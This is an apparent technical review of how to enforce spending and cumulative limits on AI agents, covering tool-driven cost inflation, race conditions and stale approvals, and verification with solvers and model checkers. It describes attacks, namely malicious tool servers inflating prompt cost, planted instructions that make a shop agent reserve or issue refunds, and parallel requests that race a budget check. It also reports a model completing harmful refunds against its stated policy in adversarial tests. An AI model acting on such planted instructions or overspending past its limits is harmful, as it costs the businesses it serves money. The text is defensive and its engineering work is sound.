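The researchers ran 243 sessions on six model families. In the most extreme session, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. That ratio depends heavily on the length of the first call, so the dollar figures are more useful. Of 69 attack sessions with a listed price, 51 cost more than $0.10, and the most expensive cost $3.404. The most expensive of nine ordinary sessions cost $0.025, but those sessions had a different task, so the comparison is approximate. These sums are small for a single session, but an attacker who controls a popular service could affect many sessions.

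The defence checks four quantities before each model call: the size of the prompt, its growth since the last call, the number of tool calls, and the total cost. When 41 recorded attacks were replayed against it, it stopped all of them. The growth check was by far the most useful, and usually triggered on the second or third turn.

The cost check is a circuit breaker that blocks further calls once the total cost passes a threshold, so the call that crosses the threshold still runs. Across seven attack patterns designed to test the defence, the highest cost was $0.105 against a threshold of $0.10. With the growth check switched off, one pattern reached $0.127. The overruns were small because each call was cheap. If an agent's calls cost $3 each, it could overrun by $3.

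In a separate test of the cost check alone, a fixed threshold also interrupted 9 of 24 legitimate tasks, each with nine of ten milestones complete. A schedule that could raise the ceiling to $0.16 after verified progress didn't interrupt any tasks before completion. But it also allowed more spending, so the test doesn't show that checking progress helped.

Shortening old answers removes much of the attacker's leverage. Keeping the full text of past answers raised the average session cost by 21% to 36% compared with summarising or deleting them. When old answers were deleted, the agent completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results with each of two providers. When they were summarised, it completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other.

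### Where to put the check

Errico lists four places where a company can intercept an agent's actions: a gateway that carries the calls, a library inside the agent's program, the operating-system kernel, and an integration by the software vendor. For a numeric limit, the practical options are usually a gateway, the tool, the outside provider, and the model's text generation.

| Location | What it does well | Main weakness |
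|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Covers many tools and sees the caller's identity | Doesn't know how many orders a filter matches unless trusted code looks them up |
| Tool | Knows the exact effect and covers every caller, including staff scripts | Every tool needs its own correct check |
| Provider | The company's own code can't bypass it | Usually knows nothing of the shop's teams or its spending elsewhere |
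| Text generation | Can steer the model to a permitted call straight away | Covers only the agent, and the total may change before the call runs |

The shop can combine the first two. The gateway establishes who is calling, and the refund tool's trusted code finds the orders and makes the reservation just before it pays. A provider's cap is then a second barrier. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, for instance, the agent pays through instructions that set a maximum amount, such as single-use virtual cards. If a bug caused a purchasing tool to submit a $3,000 charge to a card limited to $300, the provider would decline it.

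The check on the cost of model calls belongs in the program that makes them. Zhang and colleagues reported their attack to the maintainers of the Python toolkit for MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The maintainers replied that limiting what goes back to the model is the host application's job. Tool servers rarely provide this check. In a full review of 95 randomly chosen code repositories for such servers, the researchers found a relevant safeguard in 17, and only one limited cost.

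#### Checking while the model writes

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, moved the check into text generation. Their system, Agent-C, translates the operator's rules and the history of tool calls into logical formulas. Once the model has written a complete call, a solver (a program that tests whether formulas can all be true together) checks whether making the call after that history would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another. With open-weight models, Agent-C can go back to an earlier point in the text. Commercial providers don't expose enough detail for that, so their models have to start the call again.

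One rule in the Agent-C tests requires a refund to go to the original payment method or a gift card. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful action in 29% of adversarial shop tasks, even though its instructions contained the policy. With Agent-C, no model broke a rule in any test, largely because the system blocks every call that fails the check. The agents also completed more tasks within the rules, which is a more informative result. Sonnet 4.5's rate on ordinary shop tasks rose from 76.5% to 80.5%. For an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, Agent-C increased the average time per ordinary task by 44% compared with no safeguard.

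Agent-C accepts a call only if the solver confirms it, so it refuses the call if the solver runs out of time. Its rule language has no operator for adding up past calls, but a rule can read values from the tool's records, so the shop could supply the running total there. A bigger problem is that Agent-C assumes no other process changes those records. In the shop, staff and other agents also issue refunds, so a call that is within the limit while the model is writing it may exceed the limit by the time the tool runs it. Agent-C could reduce refusals, but the reservation would still have to happen at the enforcement point.

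### Spending alerts and hard limits

A hard limit refuses the call, whereas an alert only notifies a person that spending has passed a threshold, and the agent carries on until that person acts. Ye and Tan describe a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. They spent an average of about $4,300 a day, so an alert on the first day could have saved most of the money. The ledger agent described earlier spent about as much in under an hour, so nobody had time to respond.

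Some provider controls fall between the two, because they cut off access automatically but only after new billing figures arrive, which InfoQ reported takes a day on AWS. Khan lists AWS Budgets, which can revoke access when spending passes a threshold, along with OpenAI's organisation limits and Anthropic's workspace limits. The customer's own code can't bypass these controls, but they can't give each agent in a session its own budget or cap spending across several providers.

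A setting labeled "budget" or "limit" may refuse calls once spending reaches the set amount, or it may only send an email alert. To find out which, a builder can set it to $1 in a test account, keep making small calls, and check whether the provider refuses them and how far past $1 the bill gets.

Alerts are still useful below a hard limit. If the shop notifies staff when a team reaches $4,000, staff can check whether the refunds are genuine before the enforcement point starts refusing them at $5,000.

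## Keeping the limit under parallel calls and delayed approvals

Agents often send several tool calls at once, and a business may run many copies of the same agent in parallel. A limit that holds when calls arrive one at a time can fail when they overlap, even if every check is correct.

### Two checks against the same total

Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, reduce the failure to its smallest case. A team may transfer 10 credits a day and has already transferred 9. Two agents then request a transfer of 1 credit each at the same moment:

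| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Credits spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check: 9 + 1 ≤ 10, allow | | 9 |
| 2 | | Check: 9 + 1 ≤ 10, allow | 9 |
| 3 | Transfer goes through | | 10 |
| 4 | | Transfer goes through | 11 |

Peng and Wu call this stale authorization, which means acting on an approval after the total that justified it has changed. Both checks were correct for the total they used, but B's approval became wrong at step 3, and no program rechecked the total before step 4. The database doesn't detect a conflict because the two transfers change the records of different accounts and conflict only through the team's total.

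In the shop, two calls that each refund 180 orders at $20 could both read a total of $0 and together pay out $7,200. An attacker can cause this deliberately by sending twenty emails in the same second. If each email starts its own conversation, and each conversation gets a $3,600 call past the check before any of them updates the total, the shop loses $72,000.

### Counting requests or responses

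In Dogwood, AWS's language for rules about past events, a single word can cause the same failure. The engine records a request event when it authorizes a call and a response event after the tool has finished successfully. InfoQ retells a trace from AWS's announcement, in which an agent sends three $2,000 transfers under a $5,000 limit before any of them has settled:

| Transfer | Rule that sums responses | Rule that sums requests |
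|---|---|---|
| First | $0, allow | $2,000, allow |
| Second | $0, allow | $4,000, allow |
| Third | $0, allow | $6,000, refuse |

A sum of responses also leaves out the call being decided, because that call has no response yet. The rule would have to add its amount separately, even if calls never overlapped, whereas a sum of requests already includes it.

Summing requests is safe only if the engine decides one call at a time, because two simultaneous decisions could use the same sum. AWS meets this condition by allowing only one authorization at a time per session, but each authorization ends before the tool runs, so this restriction can't protect a sum of responses.

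When a limit counts requests, failed calls also use up the allowance. If the payment company is down when the agent requests 180 refunds at $20, the rule still counts $3,600 for the next 24 hours, and the agent can't repeat the call when the company is back. AWS nevertheless recommends that caps count attempts, and that prerequisites such as an identity check depend on outcomes. Counting attempts is the safer choice for a spending limit, though a short outage in the morning can stop refunds for the day.

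Using Dogwood's error events to subtract failed calls from the sum would return their allowance, but it would also create a new way to exceed the limit. According to AWS's manual, the engine records an error both when a tool fails and when a policy refuses the call, but it records a request event only for calls it has authorized. A refused request for $380,000 would subtract $380,000 that was never in the sum. A tool may also report an error for a payment that went through. A reservation avoids these problems because it counts from the moment of the request, and the enforcement point lowers it only once the outcome is known.

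#### How far a late counter can overshoot

Some products are designed to count usage only after an action goes through. AWS's gateway records a model call's tokens after the response arrives, and AWS warns that usage may temporarily exceed the configured rate. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* describes a 24-hour limit on the value that can leave an agent's cryptocurrency wallet. MetaMask estimates each transaction's value before signing but adds it to the total only after successful submission. The owner must approve anything above the limit through a second device or code. The policy doesn't cover what happens when an agent sends several transactions in parallel. An owner can test this by setting a $10 limit and sending two $6 transfers at the same time.

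The possible overshoot depends on how many calls overlap. Suppose at most k calls run at once, each costs at most m, and a call may start only if the settled total plus its own cost is within the limit B. When a call starts, those two amounts come to at most B, and the other k − 1 running calls add at most m each. Spending therefore never exceeds

B + (k − 1) × m

Under a $5,000 limit, three parallel $2,000 transfers can bring the total to as much as $9,000. This happens when $3,000 has already settled, so each transfer computes a total of exactly $5,000 and is allowed.

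A builder who can't replace a late counter can cap the number of parallel calls at k and lower the threshold by (k − 1) × m, where m is the maximum amount per call. With five parallel refunds of at most $100 each, a threshold of $4,600 keeps the total within $5,000. This doesn't work for large calls. With three parallel $2,000 transfers, the same $5,000 limit would require a threshold of $1,000, which would block every $2,000 transfer.

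### Making the check and the update one step

The simplest fix is a global lock, which lets only one call at a time go from reading the total to finishing the payment. It is easy to get right and protects any rule the shop adds later. But teams have to wait for each other's calls to finish. If each payment takes half a second, a call that refunds 180 orders blocks all other calls for 90 seconds.

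A developer can instead put the check and the update into one database transaction, a group of reads and writes that the database completes as a unit or not at all. For a total that never resets, the shop can reserve $3,600 for a team with a single statement, with amounts in cents:

```
UPDATE totals
SET reserved = reserved + 360000
WHERE team = 'returns'
  AND settled + reserved + 360000 <= 500000;
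```

In PostgreSQL, the second of two such statements waits for the first and then tests the updated total. If the statement changes no row, the enforcement point refuses the call. For a sliding window, the transaction should lock the team's row, add up the last 24 hours of charges and the open reservations, and then insert the new reservation.

Wrapping the check in a transaction is not enough without that lock. Under PostgreSQL's default setting, two transactions can each add up the charges, find $0 and insert $3,600. The stricter "serializable" setting makes one of them fail, and the program then has to rerun it from the start.

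Peng and Wu object that hand-written transactions are hard to maintain. The rule ends up inside the code that moves the money, so every change to the rule means changing trusted code, and an auditor has to read that code to learn what the rule is.

Locking only the affected budgets lets different teams work at the same time. Each call must lock every total that its rules read or its effect changes. A refund that also counts toward the shop's $12,000 account limit must lock the account's total too. All calls should take their locks in the same order, or two calls can each hold a lock the other needs. Because all six teams share the account's total, holding that lock during payment would again make every team wait.

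With a reservation, the enforcement point holds the lock only while it compares S + R + r with the limit and adds r to R. The payment then runs without a lock, because R already counts it. This suits slow payments through an outside company. It takes more bookkeeping, and the enforcement point may refuse a call because of a reservation that later proves larger than necessary.

### Policy-state serializability

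These repairs all aim at a property that Peng and Wu call policy-state serializability. Calls may overlap, but there must be some order in which the rules, applied to one call at a time, would have given the same decisions. The two 1-credit transfers have no such order, because the total would already be 10 before whichever came second, and the rules would have refused it.

For the formal version, let σᵢ be the policy state just before the i-th call in the line, meaning the recorded totals and any other changeable facts the rules may read. The decision dᵢ and the next state must satisfy

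dᵢ = rules(requestᵢ, facts(σᵢ, requestᵢ))

σᵢ₊₁ = effect(σᵢ, requestᵢ) if dᵢ is "allow"

σᵢ₊₁ = σᵢ if dᵢ is "refuse"

A history of finished calls is policy-state serializable if the calls can be ordered so that each one satisfies these equations and the effects and final state match those of the real history. If one call finished before another began, it must also come first in that order.

The real-time condition prevents an auditor from excusing an error by reordering calls that did not overlap. Suppose the system refuses a $2,000 refund at 9:00, when the team has spent nothing, and allows a $4,000 refund at 9:05. Without the condition, an auditor could place the $4,000 refund first and call the refusal correct. The condition forbids that order because the $2,000 call finished before the $4,000 call began, so the refusal was an error.

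Peng and Wu prove that every history has this property if three conditions hold:

- Evaluating the rules always ends, and the result depends only on the request and on facts that trusted code supplies.
- Each call has a set of scopes, which are names for the pieces of policy state it touches. The set covers every fact its rules read and every fact its effect reads or changes.
- When two calls share a scope, the system makes one wait, reserves the amount, or checks the facts again before it records a decision or lets an effect go through.

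The proof places each allowed call in the line at the moment its effect goes through, and each refused call at the moment the system records the refusal. Both moments fall while the call is running, so a call that finishes before another starts also comes before it in the line. Suppose one call reads a total, and another call changes that total before the first call's place in the line. By the second condition, the two calls share a scope, so by the third, the system would have made one wait, protected the amount or checked again. Each decision therefore matches the facts at its place in the line.

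The theorem also holds only if every change to the totals goes through the system, so the guarantee fails if a script writes directly to the database. For the shop, the theorem fills a gap in the earlier proof that E ≤ S + R ≤ B, which assumed that comparing the total and adding the reservation happen in one step. Policy-state serializability doesn't make the rule itself correct, since a rule that counts only $20 against the limit for refunding 8,000 orders could still satisfy it.

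### The MasuGate experiments

Peng and Wu built a prototype, MasuGate, that keeps the rules in a policy language and takes the necessary locks automatically. A developer writes a short contract for each total and each effect. For a team budget, the view that reads the team's spending and the transfer that adds to it both declare the scope `team-budget:{team}`. When a request arrives, MasuGate identifies its scopes, locks them, evaluates the rule and makes the transfer before releasing the locks.

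In the main test, 256 transfers competed for one team's budget, which had room for 50. Peng and Wu compared MasuGate with four other set-ups, each run with five random seeds. In two of them, the check and the transfer were separate steps. One of these used Cedar, and the calling program supplied the current total in the request.

| Set-up | Mean transfers made | Most stale authorizations in a run |
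|---|---|---|
| Check, then transfer | 79.4 | 30 |
| Cedar, with the caller supplying the total | 80.8 | 31 |
| Global lock | 50 | 0 |
| Hand-written transaction | 50 | 0 |
| MasuGate with scoped locks | 50 | 0 |
| MasuGate with reservations | 50 | 0 |

The two set-ups that ran the check and the transfer as separate steps overspent the budget by about 60%. Cedar correctly evaluated the number it received, but that number was out of date by the time the transfer ran. The 60% figure depends on how many calls overlap, so it is a poor guide to other systems. The results with zero overspending are stronger evidence, because they match the theorem's prediction. But the global lock and the hand-written transaction also prevented overspending, so the reasons to choose MasuGate over them have to be speed and maintenance.

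To measure speed, Peng and Wu ran 512 transfers from 32 parallel clients across 16 separate budgets. With no extra work inside each transfer, the global lock was fastest, at about 102 transfers a second, compared with 89 for both the hand-written transaction and MasuGate's scoped locks. When each transfer took an extra 10 milliseconds, the global lock fell to 52.7 a second, while scoped locks reached 86.4. Reservations reached about 64 because they did extra bookkeeping, even though no call in this test had to wait for approval. A real payment request can easily take longer than 10 milliseconds, so holding a global lock during payment would probably slow the shop down more than it slowed transfers in this test.

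To compare maintenance work, Peng and Wu made five changes to the rules, such as adding a limit per agent and lengthening the window from 24 hours to seven days. MasuGate needed 18 changed lines of policy and 4 of trusted code, while the hand-written version needed 22 lines, all in trusted code. The totals were equal, but most of MasuGate's changes were in the policy, where an auditor can read them and a mistake can't corrupt the payment code. Peng and Wu wrote these small examples themselves, so the figures are only a rough guide.

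#### A simulated purchasing department

A larger test simulated 256 purchases by agents that shared three kinds of limit: a daily cost per agent, a budget per team and the stock of each item. Half the purchases went to a busy team and a popular item, and a fifth needed human approval. The comparison systems were Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT) and Omnigent, another policy system for agents. Both have built-in cost limits. The figures are means over five runs:

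| System | Purchases made | Valid purchases | Stale authorizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGT | 71.6 | 59.0 | 12.6 |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 | 41.4 |
| MasuGate, either version | 70.6 | 70.6 | 0 |

AGT's results show the cause most clearly. Its cost guard checks and charges an agent's daily cost in one step, and no agent exceeded that limit in any run. In the same runs, AGT checked team budgets and stock before a delay and updated them afterwards. Every run ended with one team over budget and one item oversold. A product with a sound cost limit therefore may not protect other totals.

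Peng and Wu chose how to connect AGT and Omnigent to the database, and either might do better with a different integration. The agents followed a script instead of using a language model, and the whole test ran on one machine. The more serious limitation for the shop is that the purchases involved no outside service, whereas a refund goes through an outside payment company that can't take part in the shop's transaction. Peng and Wu outline a remedy much like the shop's sequence of reserving, paying and settling, but leave building and testing it to future work.

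### Approvals that arrive after the total has moved

Human approval can lengthen the time between check and payment from milliseconds to hours. Suppose the shop requires staff to approve any call above $1,000. At 10:00 the agent asks to refund 180 orders at $20 each, and the request waits. At 10:30 it asks to refund 30 other orders at $20 each, which needs no approval. At 11:00 staff approve the first request. If the system carries it out without rechecking the limit, the team will have refunded 210 orders despite a limit of 200. Peng and Wu call this a stale approval.

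One remedy is to check the limits again at 11:00. The enforcement point would then refuse, because 30 + 180 is more than 200. This keeps the limit, but it wastes the employee's work and makes 180 customers wait because 30 others who asked later were handled first.

The other remedy is to reserve the 180 orders at 10:00 and keep the reservation until someone decides. Only 20 orders are then left when the 10:30 request arrives, so the enforcement point refuses it at once, and the approved refunds go ahead at 11:00.

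Peng and Wu tested these options with one transfer that waited a second for approval, 16 transfers by other teams, and one competing transfer from the same team:

| While the approval is pending | Other teams' transfers finished during the wait | Competing transfer | Approved transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a global lock | 0 of 16 | Waits | Goes through |
| Keep no lock and check again at the end | 16 of 16 | Goes through | Refused |
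| Keep a lock on the team's budget | 16 of 16 | Waits about a second, then refused | Goes through |
| Keep a reservation | 16 of 16 | Refused at once | Goes through |

In a larger version of the test, a tenth of the transfers needed approval. Checking the limit again at the end invalidated every pending approval, while team locks and reservations invalidated none. Every approval was lost because the test was designed so that competing transfers always had time to use up the budget. In a shop that rarely comes near its limit, most approvals would remain valid after a second check.

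Keeping approvals valid slowed the prototype down when many teams were active. With up to eight teams, all unrelated transfers finished during the one-second wait. With 64 teams, only 12.4% finished in that time with reservations and 7.5% with team locks. Even when the prototype instead checked again at the end, only 18.0% finished, so much of the delay came from its queueing and database work. Human approval in a shop would take far longer than a second, which makes holding any lock throughout the wait impractical.

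An attacker can exploit reservations. A planted instruction that gets the agent to request $4,900 in refunds late on Friday could block the team's other refunds until Monday. Pending requests should expire, perhaps after two hours. This is safe if the enforcement point cancels the request and releases the reserved money in the same transaction, because no payment request has left the shop yet. If staff approve a request after it expires, the agent has to submit it again.

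A reservation preserves only the amount, so the tool still has to recheck each order before it pays.

#### One approval, two payments

Parallel calls can also use the same approval twice. In AWS's sample rules for a banking agent, a trade of $25,000 or more needs an advisor's approval, and each approval is meant to cover one trade. The rule allows the trade if an advisor gave approval in the last 24 hours and the agent has not completed a trade since that approval. A trade counts as completed when AWS records a response event, shortly after the call ends. If the agent requests a second large trade while the first is still running, the engine allows both on one approval because the first is not yet recorded as completed.

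Switching this rule from responses to requests would not fix it, because the current request would then count as a trade since the approval, and the rule would refuse every large trade. The sample also doesn't compare the approved trade with the requested one, so approval of a $30,000 trade would satisfy the rule for a $300,000 trade. A refund rule in AWS's guide to writing policies requires the approval to name the same disputed charge, but it doesn't compare the amounts or use up the approval.

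The shop should store each approval with the saved list of orders, the amount and the reservation. When the enforcement point starts the payment, it should mark the approval as used in a single database step that succeeds only if the approval is still unused. A second call then finds no valid approval, however closely it follows the first.

### Sub-agents racing for one budget

Agents that hand work to sub-agents create the same race within a single program. In Khan's catalogue of overruns, 11 of the 110 entries, from six frameworks, involve such delegation. Many of the frameworks use Python's asyncio library, which can switch to another task whenever the current one waits, for instance for a model's reply. If a sub-agent checks the shared budget, waits for the reply and only then subtracts the cost, other sub-agents can check the same balance in the meantime.

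Khan tested such a delegation race under asyncio, and the unguarded version exceeded its budget in all 30 runs. Three guarded versions, including a Python counter with a lock, stayed within budget in all 30 runs each. Khan describes this difference as deterministic, so the results show that this unguarded program reliably fails, but they don't estimate how often other programs would.

Khan's own budget library is written in Rust, a programming language in which every value has one owner. When a program passes such a value to another function or task, ownership moves with it, and the compiler rejects any later use by the previous owner. Khan applies this rule to the budget by giving it an affine type, meaning that the program can use each budget value at most once. A coordinator can split its budget among sub-agents, but code that tries to give each of them a copy of the whole budget doesn't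 compile. The program may also discard a budget unspent, which can only reduce the total.

In the experiment, a correctly locked counter enforced the limit just as well as ownership types, but ownership types also protect against a developer who forgets the lock. Without the lock, the Python program still starts and passes any test that runs one agent at a time. The Rust compiler rejects a program that spends the same budget twice, but it doesn't check the dollar amounts, so the limit still depends on the library's cost estimates at run time.

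Few builders can use this protection today. Khan estimates that seven or eight in ten of the catalogued incidents come from Python frameworks, and none of the 21 projects in the catalogue is written in Rust. A Python version of the library marks each budget as used while the program runs and does a limited check before it starts, but it can't match the Rust compiler's guarantee. The ownership rules also apply only within one process, so if the shop's agents run on several servers, they need a shared counter store. Even within one process, Khan's extension for sharing a pool of money among many users relies on a lock.

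## Verifying that the limit holds

A limit can fail because its rule is wrong, because the design around the rule is wrong, or because the code doesn't follow them. The shop's rule might accept negative amounts, its design might let two calls read the same total, and its refund tool might never call the check. A solver can check the rule against every possible request, and a model checker can check the design against every order of events. The shop also needs tests, because neither tool runs the real program.

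### Asking a solver for a bad request

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. To check a limit, a builder describes a request that the rule allows but that breaks the limit. Any such request the solver finds is a counterexample the builder can try on the real system. If the solver proves that none exists, the rule enforces the limit for every request the description covers.

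Z3 is a widely used solver of this kind. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, introduces it as a way to reason about changes to an agent's permissions. For the shop, let E be the money paid out so far, T the recorded total S + R, n the number of orders and a the cents per order. In Python, the query is:

```
from z3 import *

E, T, n, a = Ints("E T n a")
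charge = n * a
payout = If(a > 0, charge, 0)      # negative refunds pay nothing

solve(
    0 <= E, E <= T, T <= 500000,   # the invariant holds before the call
    1 <= n, n <= 200, a <= 10000,  # the call is within the caps
    T + charge <= 500000,          # the new total is within the limit
    Or(E + payout > T + charge,    # but the record is now too low,
       T + charge > 500000)        # or the total is over the limit
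)
```

The cap on `a` has no lower bound, so the query has solutions. One is the negative refund described earlier, 50 orders at -$20 each, which leaves E at $4,900 but lowers T from $4,900 to $3,900. Z3 prints the first solution it finds, which might be less striking, such as a single order at -1 cent.

Adding the condition `1 <= a` leaves no solution. The payout then equals the charge, so E can't exceed T, and the rule keeps T within the limit. The query describes a single call, but the result covers any number of consecutive calls because each call leaves the invariant true for the next.

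A query about the recorded total alone would miss the negative refund. Without E, the builder would ask for a call where T + charge is both at most 500,000 and more than 500,000, which is impossible for any value of `a`. The builder would have a valid proof that the recorded total never exceeds $5,000, but the shop could still pay out $6,000.

The proof also depends on the description matching the real system. The `payout` line is correct only if the tool pays exactly the n orders the enforcement point counted. If the tool runs the filter again, it may pay a different number of orders. When the query allows for this, Z3 finds counterexamples even with the lower bound in place. Z3's `Ints` have no maximum, so this query can't reveal an overflow. A builder whose code multiplies before it checks the caps should use Z3's 64-bit values instead.

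### Analysing Cedar rules

Cedar users don't have to write the formulas themselves, because the toolkit described in AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* translates policies into formulas and passes them to an SMT solver. AWS wrote the translator in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and proved that the analysis is sound and complete. This means that if it reports that a property holds, the property holds for every request, and if it reports a violation, at least one request causes it.

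CNCF, the foundation that hosts Cedar, also describes this logical encoding as decidable, meaning a procedure exists that always reaches an answer. Few programming languages allow this. AWS explains that Cedar omits loops and stateful operations, so a decision depends only on the request and the data supplied with it. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives decidable policy comparison as one reason for using Cedar in OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents.

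Comparison is also the most useful check for a numeric limit. The toolkit compares two sets of policies and reports whether the first is equivalent to the second, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable because each allows something the other denies. One of AWS's sample rules allows a refund when `refundAmount < 500`. If a builder compared it with a version that also requires `refundAmount >= 1`, the toolkit should report that the sample is more permissive, because only the sample allows a refund of -20.

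The toolkit's standard checks on a single set of policies look for contradictory conditions, rules that have no effect and policies that refuse everything. AWS runs such checks when a user attaches policies to its gateway, and rejects the change if it finds an error. They wouldn't flag this sample, because it allows some refunds and refuses others, as a sensible rule would. The builder therefore has to check separately whether it allows negative amounts.

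The comparison is worth repeating after every edit. In an example from AWS, a discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and someone adds a condition that limits the exclusion to orders above 200 units. The new rule allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule refused, even though the extra condition makes it look stricter. The analysis reports the new rule as more permissive.

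The analysis treats `used_cents` in the shop's `permit` rule as another number in the request. It can show that the rule is correct for every value of `used_cents`, but not that the counter store supplied the correct value.

### What Dogwood loses

Dogwood's temporal conditions, which depend on the agent's history, don't work with Cedar's automated reasoning tools. InfoQ reports that a set of policies can't be formally analyzed once it includes temporal conditions, and that AWS gives this as its reason for building a separate language instead of extending Cedar.

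A builder therefore has to choose between Dogwood and plain Cedar. Dogwood keeps the running total itself, but no solver can check the rule. With plain Cedar, trusted code supplies the total, so a solver can check the rule but the builder has to verify the counter. Plain Cedar suits the shop better because AWS keeps a separate history for each session, so the shop needs its own counter anyway. Paier and Miculan propose another option, Strobilus, a research language that handles changing policy data alongside an unmodified Cedar.

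Someone who does use Dogwood has to rely on tests. A builder can run a rule against invented histories in AWS's open-source interpreter, which AWS intends for exploring and testing rules, not for authorizing real requests. AWS's manual supplies some expected results. Under the 3,000 limit, for example, the third transfer of 1,000 must fail. The gateway also has a `LOG_ONLY` mode for observing what a rule would decide before enforcing it. A limit left in that mode stops nothing, so someone has to confirm that the live gateway is set to `ENFORCE`.

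AWS has since added Greenlight, a service in preview that helps write such rules. In *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, Pogorelec (2026) explains that a language model drafts the policies, and automated reasoning flags conflicts and any paths to resources the agent shouldn't reach. A team can see which recorded calls a change would block before accepting it. The article doesn't mention running totals, so a shop should test Greenlight on a cumulative limit before relying on it for one.

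### Checking the design

The Z3 query treats each call as one uninterrupted step, but in a real system another call can run between the check and the update. To look for errors caused by such overlaps, model checking explores every state that a simplified version of the system can reach.

In the earlier race between two $3,600 calls, the two checks and two updates can happen in six orders. In four of them, both checks come before either update, so both calls pass. A model checker would report one of those four as a counterexample, listed step by step. If each call checks and updates in a single step, only two orders remain, and the second call fails in both.

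The steps of ten calls can run in about 2.4 quadrillion orders. Model checkers reduce the work by merging orders that lead to the same state, but builders still have to keep their models small. A check with three calls doesn't prove that the limit holds with four, although a race like this one already appears with two.

Several tools support this work. TLA+ is a language for writing such models, Verus proves that code in the programming language Rust meets a written specification, and Loom runs small concurrent Rust programs under many possible schedules. Khan used specification checks on a model of the budget library, a ledger with six variables. Khan presents the results as evidence that the specification is consistent, not as a proof about the program. The evidence for the library's other properties varies:

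| Property | Khan's evidence |
|---|---|
| Code can't copy a budget or spend it twice | The Rust compiler rejects all nine test programs that misuse a budget |
| The library refuses a call whose reservation exceeds what is left | One line of arithmetic, which runs before each call |
| A reservation covers the call's real cost | Measurements only |
| The provider reports its charges truthfully | Not verified |
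| The compiled program stays within the budget | An open conjecture, with no violations in the experiments |

The last row remains open because a compiler bug, an optimisation or the scheduler could in principle break the limit in the compiled program even if the source code is correct. For most builders, the two rows above it matter more because providers have already reported wrong usage figures. Khan adds that a provider may leave out the final usage figure when a client cancels a response partway through, and that the library doesn't detect this. A change in how a provider divides text into tokens could also make the cost estimates too low.

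### A worst case known before the run

Before an agent starts, a builder can sometimes calculate the most it could do. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) does this for multi-step jobs. At each step, an agent attempts the work and a separate program, which the agent can't edit, checks the result. If the check fails, the agent tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

A failure late in the job can also trigger a repair, which reruns an earlier step and everything that depends on it. The rerun steps get their full number of attempts back. If step v allows mᵥ attempts and the whole job allows R repairs, then

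total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (sum of mᵥ over all steps)

The job consists of one original pass and at most R repair rounds, and each step can use up its attempts only once in each pass or round. For example, a job whose three steps allow 3, 5 and 2 attempts, with at most two repair rounds, makes at most (1 + 2) × (3 + 5 + 2) = 30 attempts. If each attempt costs at most $2, the job costs at most $60.

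This bound rests on several assumptions:

- Every individual attempt and every check eventually finishes.
- The job has one shared repair allowance. If each step had its own and got it back whenever another step repaired it, two steps could keep repairing each other forever.
- The number of repairs used so far survives a restart, so the program reads it from a permanent log instead of keeping it in memory.
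- The job isn't waiting for a person's approval, because no formula can limit how long that takes.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also enforce a spending ceiling during each attempt, and reserve part of it so a stopped agent can leave notes for whoever takes over. The ceiling doesn't cover the checking program's running time, because a check that is cut short gives no verdict.

The proof establishes that a job ends and that it can report success only if every step has a recorded verdict. The rest of the system was tested but not proved correct. The bound of 30 attempts applies to each job separately, so a shop that runs ten such jobs a day could make 300 attempts and still needs a running total across jobs. The bound also doesn't limit the size of an attempt, so a single one could request thousands of refunds.

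### A limit that no code enforces

Bhardwaj and colleagues found six cases in their own work where they had declared a limit but no code enforced it. One of these limits was among the assumptions of a proposition in their paper. Anyone reading the declarations would have thought the limits were active.

The shop's settings page could easily show a limit of 200 orders that the refund tool never reads. Ordinary tests would still pass, because a refund of three orders works with or without a limit.

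The researchers listed three safeguards in the part of their program that schedules steps and found that only one had a test. They added tests for the other two, then removed each safeguard in turn to see which test failed. When they removed the rule that repairs must wait until no other step can run, its test failed as it should. Without the repair count from the permanent log, the test never finished, because the program went on repairing without limit. A builder should therefore give every test a time limit and count a timeout as a failure.

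If removing a piece of the enforcement makes no test fail, either no test covers that piece or it never did anything. The builder should find out which before restoring it.

Tests can also pass for the wrong reason. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 checks in their own catalogue that could pass because the thing they were meant to examine was missing. A test that only requires payouts to stay below $5,000 has the same flaw, since it passes if the refund tool is broken and pays nothing. Each test should also state which refunds must go through. The researchers found three other checks that relied on an answer from the component they were checking. The shop would make the same mistake by reading the payout from its own counter, so its tests should use the payment company's records.

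Each repeat of the same tests gives less evidence that the limit holds. After the researchers repaired their checks, the checks caught all 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work. But when the researchers damaged the work in new ways, 23.3% got past the same checks. The shop should likewise write new attacks once it has blocked the old ones.

### What a simple overrun test covers

In *AgentWall*, Aravind (2026) tested a numeric limit on a running program. AgentWall is an enforcement point for agents that work on a developer's own computer. With a limit of 30 calls to a command-running tool, Aravind sent 35 calls in a row within 60 seconds. AgentWall allowed the first 30 and refused the last five, and its log listed the rate limit as the reason for each refusal.

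This is a good basic test because it shows that the limit exists, takes effect at the right call and doesn't block calls below it. But Aravind sent the calls one after another, so the test couldn't reveal a race condition. Every call used the same tool and counted equally, so it didn't test sums, negative values or filters that match thousands of records. It also didn't include a crash, a retry or a second session.

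The benchmark script sent its calls directly through AgentWall, so the test doesn't show whether a real agent could reach the tool another way. Aravind lists this as a limitation. The log also comes from AgentWall itself, so it confirms AgentWall's decisions but not what the computer then did.

### Acceptance checklist

The shop can run the following tests against the payment company's test system. Each test starts with a total of zero and uses orders with no refunds. The amounts assume only the three original limits, so a shop that has added session limits or staff approval needs to adjust the amounts.

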